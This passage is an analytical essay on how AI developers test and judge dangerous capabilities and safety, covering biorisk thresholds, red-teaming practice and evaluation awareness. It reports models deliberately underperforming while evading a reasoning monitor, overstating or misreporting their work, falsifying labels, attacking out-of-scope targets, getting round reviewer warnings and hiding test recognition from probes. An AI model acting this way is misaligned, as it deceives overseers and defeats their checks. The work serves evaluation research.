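The developer then states its threshold in words or in numbers. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is in words, and a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise. A threshold in words can stay in use when tests change, but somebody has to judge whether a model has reached it. Anyone can check whether a model has reached a numerical threshold, though the result means little once the test is too easy for current models. Anthropic sets numbers for individual tests, which it calls benchmarks of notable capability, but exceeding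 one does not trigger CB-2.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2 but asked what kind of higher score would have put it at that level. The question is fair because, without an answer, outsiders can't tell how close the model came, and Anthropic could get used to slightly higher scores with every release without noticing that it had raised the threshold.

Developers also have to decide what to do when a model is just short of a threshold. Anthropic restricted biology research on Mythos 5 and 5.1 more tightly than on weaker models, although it judged both to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers make many decisions about models in this range. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model eases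 particular bottlenecks. Warning levels would make a developer's decisions easier to predict, but each would need its own tests, and good tests are already scarce.

### Tasks that stand in for a weapon

Developers cannot test a model by having it build a working biological weapon, so testers use proxy tasks. Anthropic's two automated tests for CB-2 come from a partnership with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what the laboratory measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

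The other test uses a harmless virus, AAV, whose protein shell carries DNA into cells in gene therapy. The model estimates the probability that each of 1,000 altered versions of the shell will assemble properly.

Neither data set is public, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and neither test involves anything dangerous. The drawback is that the tests cover only part of what a weapons team would have to do. Sequence design contributes to many threats, including enhanced pathogens and new toxins, but the team would also have to produce, formulate and spread the agent. Anthropic calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient".

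OpenAI chose other proxies for GPT-6.2, which it released in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately. Sequitur Research, an outside group, had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on the result.

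These tasks come closer than RNA design to testing research judgement and original ideas, which Anthropic thinks its own models lack. But 21 results is a small sample, and OpenAI describes all three tests as exploratory.

Developers sometimes choose the same proxy. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists packaging prediction for AAV capsids (the virus's protein shells) among its biological tests. Shared tasks could let outsiders compare models across companies, but only if the data, time limits and tools match.

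A developer must also decide when to drop a test. One of Anthropic's older tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The automatic grader may wrongly pass or reject designs. Keeping the test would let Anthropic compare new models with earlier ones, but the company no longer trusts the scores to show whether the designs would work. It reported the scores for completeness and plans to retire the test.

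### Getting the model to try

To elicit a model's capabilities, developers first choose which version to test. Customers will use the finished model, but it refuses many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Anthropic generally used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for the red teaming and the automated CB-1 tests, and ran the two CB-2 tests on the final model.

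Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused. Anthropic also suspects that this version made more errors of scientific judgement than the finished model. This complicates the assessment because poor judgement is one of Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The company kept its conclusion because it readily saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but it says the problem modestly reduced its confidence.

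The version also matters in tests of safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of several configurations of the same model. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused SecureBio's questions about evading DNA screening, although the versions with full production safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester with access only to the full product would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals because the filters hid it.

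The developer also decides how much time and computing power to allow. On the RNA task, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Dyno's human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Similar limits make the comparison with people fair, but someone misusing the model has no reason to keep to them.

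*Review of the CB risk determination*, another LessWrong post, estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, valuing the tokens at $50 and a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. This comparison is crude, but the difference in resources matters because models often do better on hard tasks with a larger budget.

Anthropic's own results give some support to this objection. In a separate condition, it gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded attempts by an earlier model to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because the models got both a bigger budget and the graded attempts, the result doesn't show the effect of the budget alone. Scores at several budgets would show that effect.

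A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected this, and according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. This matters in a test of ability if the model then deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, but monitors can miss it.

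### From scores to a verdict

Each model attempted the RNA task eight times, and Anthropic set two benchmarks for the average result. The lower one required an average better than 75% of the human participants, and the higher one required an average better than all of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both prediction and design. On prediction, its average beat 90% of the participants, and one of its attempts beat them all. The average is a good guide to what an ordinary user will get. The best attempt matters more if an attacker can run the model many times and identify the good result, though in biology identifying it may take an expensive experiment.

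Updating the testing software can also change a ranking. On a virology exam with images, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 with an older version of the software. With the updated version, they scored 0.55 and 0.59 respectively. Anthropic treats the differences as too small to matter, which is reasonable, and it published both sets of scores. If it had published only one, readers could have concluded that the model with the higher score in that set was better at virology.

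Mythos 5.1 also passed the benchmark on the AAV test, where its reasoning alone beat a standard program trained on proteins. It therefore passed at least one benchmark of notable capability on each of the two automated CB-2 tests, and it was people who reached the negative verdict.

A panel of specialists worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

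A tabletop exercise by Frontier Design Group produced less reassuring evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

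That result seems to point towards CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce specialists. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely closed the gap with the specialists in this scenario, though the specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical details. Anthropic gave more weight to four faults it considers disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, and gave confident estimates and plans that ignored the constraints it had been given. Better prompting and tools reduced some of these faults, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

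Expert judgement can catch failures that don't show up in a score, such as a plan that needs more laboratory space than the team has. But experts are expensive and disagree, as the chemists did. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic's verdict but notes that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, and recommends recruiting more.

The exercises for Mythos 5.2 seem to have been larger. In the passages of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Developers could reach different verdicts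 depending on whether they give more weight to time saved or to feasibility.

### Approval and wording

Someone then has to approve the verdict. The team that ran the tests knows their weak points but may be attached to its work. A separate committee is more detached but usually works from a summary, and MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests that its members will be more confident in the results than the testers are. Google DeepMind's framework has a governance body approve safety cases. In its biology chapter, Anthropic writes "we have determined" without naming a person or committee.

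Anthropic words the same judgement with different degrees of certainty within one card. In the summary, it writes that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". In the biology chapter, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold, and that it "conservatively" treats such models as having the capabilities. The safeguards are the same either way, but someone who reads only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding.

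The summary is more cautious than the chapter about CB-2. It attaches "some uncertainty" to the judgement, while the chapter gives reasons for doubt but concludes a few paragraphs later that the model "does not cross" the threshold.

OpenAI words its result differently. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests of High and Critical biological capability. In the determination that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that both GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but not that they fall short of Critical. The reader has to infer this from the level OpenAI assigned.

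Google, which cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon is approaching its first-level threshold for biology, is more guarded than either.

All three companies describe models that might seriously help someone with biology and that they release with safeguards. But some of their statements are easier to refute than others. One convincing demonstration that Mythos 5.1 can replace a rare specialist would refute Anthropic's. Few people would dispute OpenAI's, because OpenAI already concedes the ability. Almost no result could refute Google's, since a model can approach a threshold for a long time. These differences don't show which model is the most dangerous, because the companies' thresholds and tests differ too.

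OpenAI and Anthropic reach opposite conclusions on cybersecurity. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts against recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, even though it failed against fully protected targets and left the 15 hardest challenges in an outside firm's evaluation unsolved.

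Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's Tier 2, which requires a model to conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously, with new attack methods and the persistence to adapt. Help Net Security reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. Both claims may be right, because finding a known flaw is a much smaller task than running a whole operation alone. The published scores don't establish that OpenAI's model is far more dangerous, though a reader who compared only the labels would probably conclude that it is.

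### Who looks for harm, and what they are told

Expert red teaming decided Anthropic's CB-2 verdict, so it matters who does this work and how their employers organise it. Two interview studies examine more routine red teaming, which looks for harmful output that might reach ordinary users.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Some worked at technology companies, and others worked at universities or specialist firms, or on government projects. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red teamers and did little research on users, so subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after release. They blame what they call organisational resistance, inertia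 and mediocracy.

A young team without user research may well find a model that gives out bomb recipes but miss one that slowly worsens a lonely person's depression. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' contacts, so the sample may reflect one professional circle.

Reusing data can also narrow the search for failures. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. The practitioners' training influenced whether they saw the job as looking for unknown failures or as classifying outputs. Some wrote datasets from scratch, while others adapted existing ones or collected human conversations with models.

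Reusing a test dataset saves work and lets people compare models, but the new user inherits its definition of harm. In AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings, harm means breaking the model's own safety constraints. HarmBench instead uses a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A dataset like AdvBench can't reveal a harm that the developer's rules failed to anticipate. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. Some harms emerge only over several turns of conversation, or in another language.

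Both studies depend on what people chose to tell interviewers. They show how an organisation can miss a harm but not how often this happens, and they provide little evidence about panels of weapons specialists.

The wording of red-teaming instructions has a measurable effect. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) first reviewed 38 human red-teaming exercises and 190 papers on automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some never stated what would count as harm.

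They then took five real sets of instructions for human red teamers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific added instructions for making the poison ricin. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and aimed them at five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a successful attack. There were 20,812 usable replies.

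Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the target behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Medium-length instructions succeeded 14.9% of the time, short ones 18.0% and long ones 19.2%. The level of detail had a smaller effect overall, with success rates of 18.3% for the broadest wording, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific, but it mattered a lot in some cases. Against GLM-5.2, one of the stronger targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and instructions about ricin 5.3%, probably because the specific request triggered refusals.

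In Feffer and colleagues' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm the attacker was told to look for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target model shifted them by about 1.31. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model, so a red team may find few harms because of its instructions. Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions or at least describe them. Anthropic published the scale its experts used to rate Mythos 5.1, but its account of the exercise does not include the instructions they received.

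The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than those on detail and type of harm because Feffer and colleagues did not vary examples and definitions independently. Both came with the five original sets of instructions, so another feature of those sets may explain the difference. All the measured factors together explain only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The main patterns recurred when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a stronger, unnamed model, once as attacker and once as target. But the original instructions were written for people and the attacker was an AI, so nobody yet knows how much the same changes would affect human red teamers.

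### Models that write and grade the tests

In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, models rewrote the instructions, carried out the attacks and graded the results. Developers increasingly use models this way. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 includes an automated behavioural audit in which models do the probing. The assessment also discusses the audit's blind spots and includes a review of the whole assessment by Claude itself.

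The advantage of using a model as the grader is mainly scale. The 20,812 replies were too many to read by hand, and a fixed grader at least applies one standard throughout. It also spares people from reading some violent material, though Feffer and colleagues still had to read accounts of murder and abuse when they checked the output. But any error in the grader's standard affects every result, and a model grading a closely related model may have the same blind spots.

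Developers also use models to simulate the targets of manipulation. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, and the helpful-only version scored in the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated. Both are good reasons for doubt, but under Bloor's symmetry rule, a developer that discounts an alarming score because its targets were simulated should also discount a reassuring one for that reason.

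A model that helps to run a test also has to report honestly on its own work. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had met when reporting on a task. If such a model built a test and skipped the hard cases without saying so, the report would look complete.

Poor work by a model may also be hard to catch. When Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 for their own research, it often stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. It was also among the most capable models the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Neither finding shows that the model has ever weakened a safety test.

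The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI concedes that the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. The company did not find the exact cause of the drop. The experiment covered research tasks, not the evaluations in a system card, so it doesn't show that Astra has ever weakened a safety test.

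As a low-effort check before relying on a model to write or run its safety tests, a developer could give it comparable work without mentioning safety and see whether the quality changes. This would expose a model that treats safety work differently, but not one that is careless about everything.

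## Whether the result supports the claim

A developer can run its tests carefully, report every score accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the scores may not support the safety claim. To check this, a reader has to work out whether the test task represents the danger and how often a dangerous model would get the same reassuring score.

### Whether the task stands in for the danger

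A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. One way to check this is to see whether the test agrees with other tests of the same quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of a harmful task a model completes when it has tools, with a test that wraps harmful requests in jailbreaks. The two tests' rankings of 19 models correlated at 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the agreement suggests that they do measure compliance, but it doesn't show that either measures safety in general.

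Agreement between tests is not enough to show that a model cannot do something. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a proxy task can support such a claim only if a model that fails it must also fail the dangerous task. Someone who can't drive a car round an empty car park can't drive a lorry through a city, so failing the easy test rules out the harder task. But someone who fails a written French exam may still manage to order dinner in Paris by pointing at the menu. Likewise, a model that fails a proxy task may still be able to cause harm by a route the testers didn't think of.

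Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet this condition for misuse, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could currently justify it for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm by methods no human would use.

Anthropic calls its RNA and AAV tests "necessary but insufficient", and that logic is sound. If a weapons team needs that design skill, a model without it can't replace the team's specialist. But Mythos 5.1 passed a benchmark on each test, so the verdict depended on the faults that experts found, and those faults need the same check. Poor strategic judgement makes a model harmless only if nobody else on the team can supply that judgement, and Anthropic's threat model assumes a well-resourced team.

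OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. GPT-6 Astra stayed below that threshold on four tests of biological design, which included predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This conclusion follows only if a team developing such a threat needs this kind of design skill and can't get it elsewhere. OpenAI also lists creative ideas as a separate bottleneck, and none of the four tests measures them.

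*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) challenges the step from test results to safety claim by looking for a route to harm that the argument overlooked. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. That would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own position, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini did not have both. The reviewers found two cases in which access to a sensitive system was enough to cause severe harm without stealth. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

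The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were both accidents, and DeepMind could reply that it would not give a model such access unchecked. Knight Capital's loss was also below $1 billion, where the reviewers' own definition of severe harm starts. But the CrowdStrike failure alone shows that severe harm does not always require stealth. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks top-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use.

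Testers can partly check a proxy with data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that researchers first measure how alike various tasks are, then show that results on the proxy predict results on similar safe tasks, and only then apply the proxy results to a dangerous task. Its example of a passing standard is that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. That is a low threshold for a decision about weapons, and the last step still requires judging how similar the dangerous task is, because nobody runs it. Evidence other than benchmarks needs a similar check, including the disputed staff survey that Anthropic used in its claims about automated research.

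### Scores without an explanation

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that analyses developers' safety claims, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that the results mostly did not support the companies' claims. His main complaint was that the companies published scores, often high ones, without explaining why the scores indicated safety or what score would have changed their conclusions.

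Stein-Perlman's clearest example was OpenAI's biology results for o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, implying that they could not do so yet. But o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four tests, and OpenAI considered the other nearly too easy to distinguish between strong models. To Stein-Perlman, these scores seemed to suggest that o3 had the dangerous ability. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which it had released under stricter protections, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepted that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though DeepMind had not said what score would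 worry it.

One commenter defended the companies' high thresholds because tests at the time required no long-term memory and little context, so a model could match experts on a test and be far less useful to someone doing the real work. Another reported that Sonnet 4 could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and told testers who couldn't get it to do so that the problem was their own skill. Both may have been right, since a written exam can overstate a model's practical ability and a badly run hacking test can understate it. But the first reply doesn't address Stein-Perlman's main complaint. If OpenAI thought its biology tests exaggerated what o3 could do, it could have written this down and named a test that didn't.

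Developers have improved since then. OpenAI's card for Astra compares the model's scores on the biology tests with thresholds, several of which come from human experts' scores. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests related to helping novices, and OpenAI treated the model as High. A reader who disagrees can now dispute a particular threshold.

### How much a clean result shows

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to do something harmful and it never does, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A model with failure rate p would get through all 300 attempts without a failure with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. If people then make 100,000 such attempts on the released model, up to about 1,000 could succeed without contradicting the test. Lowering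 the bound to one failure in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no failures.

An upper bound on a failure rate applies only to the conditions of the test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra never falsified a label, which puts the upper bound at about 15 failures in 100,000. Without that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 170 in 100,000.

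The trials also have to be independent. Anthropic had a suite of tests in which a model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, according to a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). If a model reacts the same way to every variant of a scenario, 300 clean runs amount to three trials, and three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The effective number of trials is usually somewhere between three and 300. Attackers add to the problem because they don't choose requests at random, and once one of them finds a request that works, others can copy it.

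A good result on one hacking test may not show how a model will behave on another, as two tests of Astra illustrate. OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into open-source projects. The number fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's result was accurate, and OpenAI warned that it provides limited evidence about other tasks. It did not show that Astra respects the boundaries of hacking exercises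 in general.

A null result on a test of ability calls for a different calculation. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, so that before any testing a model has a 20% probability of being dangerous. The test gives a clean result for 90% of the safe models. It also gives one for 40% of the dangerous models, because the testers don't always manage to bring the ability out. The clean group then contains 720 safe models and 80 dangerous ones, and the probability that a model in it is dangerous is

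(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 10%.

The test has only halved the risk. If better elicitation left 5% of dangerous models with a clean result, the clean group would contain 10 dangerous models among 730, or about 1.4%.

Changing the figure for safe models from 90% to 100% would hardly affect either answer. The strength of a null result as evidence depends almost entirely on how rarely a dangerous model would pass, so a developer that wants to use one to support a safety claim should try to estimate that. A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If it had the same 40% miss rate and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would lower the 10% probability to just under 5%. If both tests fail because of the same weak prompting, the probability stays at 10%.

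The inputs here are invented, and real ones would be open to dispute. Barrett and colleagues compared how likely DeepMind's evidence would be if its claims were true and if they were false, but reported their conclusions in words because the numbers were too subjective. The two team members who did this found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, though the output was not directly useful. The method is good for finding the assumption that matters most, but not for producing a figure to publish.

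### How hard the testers tried

Whether the figure is 40% or 5% depends mostly on elicitation, and the experimenter's regress makes elicitation hard to judge from a low score alone. Stein-Perlman found that two teams had scored the same model very differently on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of the benchmark, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be fair, but Stein-Perlman objected that it should have explained why.

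The number of attempts a model gets can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Astra scored 63.3% on a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The true figure lies between the two, and OpenAI sensibly used the higher one. OpenAI also describes its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

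A model could deliberately hold back on a test, and OpenAI checked whether it could detect this. It instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice exam of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would choose to do this, but it removes one reason for trusting a low score, the expectation that someone would notice if the model held back.

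### Models that recognise a test

Researchers count how often models recognise tests, usually by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks to that effect. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

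The second calculation assumes that a dangerous model recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It then passes the strong test 52.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the probability that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 1.4% to about 13%, which is higher than with the weak test. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

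Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses the cases where it recognises a test and doesn't mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude Opus. When asked after a session, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who looked only at unprompted remarks would have thought the newer model was worse at spotting tests.

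Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six open models. In every model, a simple classifier could tell test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed, and the models did not comment on being tested in response to the questions whose activations looked most like those of tests. The classifiers made many errors on individual questions, so they are better for showing that the distinction exists inside a model than for detecting it in a particular case.

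Donnelly and colleagues tested whether any current tool can detect a model that recognises an evaluation and hides it. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign whenever it recognised an evaluation and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. They then checked three families of tools for reading activations against the sign, and none found the hidden recognition reliably. However, the model mostly reacted to exam-style questions, printing the sign on 99.7% of questions from a general-knowledge exam but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The tools failed on what Donnelly and colleagues consider an easy case, and the result doesn't show how they would do on safety tests.

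It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what models do. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered three open models internally to make them more or less inclined to treat a request as a test. Making Qwen3 less suspicious doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. In some other models, greater suspicion increased compliance, perhaps because a model that treats a scenario as unreal also treats complying as harmless. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in some cases more likely to misbehave when researchers suppressed its remarks about being tested. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on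 behaviour so far. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open models in which adding or removing these remarks had small effects at most.

These results don't justify discarding every test that a model recognises, but they do mean that developers should show that recognition doesn't explain a good result. OpenAI made a reasonable attempt to do this. In its simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. That makes it less likely that recognition explains the improvement, though the check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the test without showing it in its reasoning.

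Anthropic went further with Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage Willison quotes, it withheld the full results of its blackmail and murder scenarios because the model had mentioned being tested so often that Anthropic no longer trusted the results. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator also declined to judge a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute noticed that Astra often considered whether its hacking challenges were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had worked out that they were fake, the 60 bad runs would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published its card.

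Training can produce a similar problem even when the model doesn't recognise the tests. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, describes a developer that runs the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, uses the results to guide the training, and releases a snapshot once it passes most of the tests. This process ensures that the released model does well on those tests, whether or not training made it safer elsewhere. Developers can address this by using new tests. OpenAI built two of its tests for Astra after training had finished. On one, Astra never tried to get round a refusal from an automated reviewer. On the other, it got round a warning in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The second result is more believable evidence of improvement, partly because Astra still got round the warning in some runs.

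### Tests that have become too easy

A developer can't use a saturated test to show that a model is below a threshold. Two of the three biology tests on which Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them, but it still treated the model as High as a precaution. That was the right decision, because a high score on a saturated test may mean either that the model has the ability or that the questions were always too easy. A developer that always chose the second explanation would never conclude that a model had reached its threshold.

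A saturated safety test can make a model look safer than it is. On OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan then tried 1,810 curated attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the failure rate in OpenAI's test, 15 independent attempts would have only about a 3% chance of at least one success, so Gray Swan's higher figure seems to reflect harder attacks as well as more attempts. Someone deciding whether to let Astra read their email should use Gray Swan's estimate.

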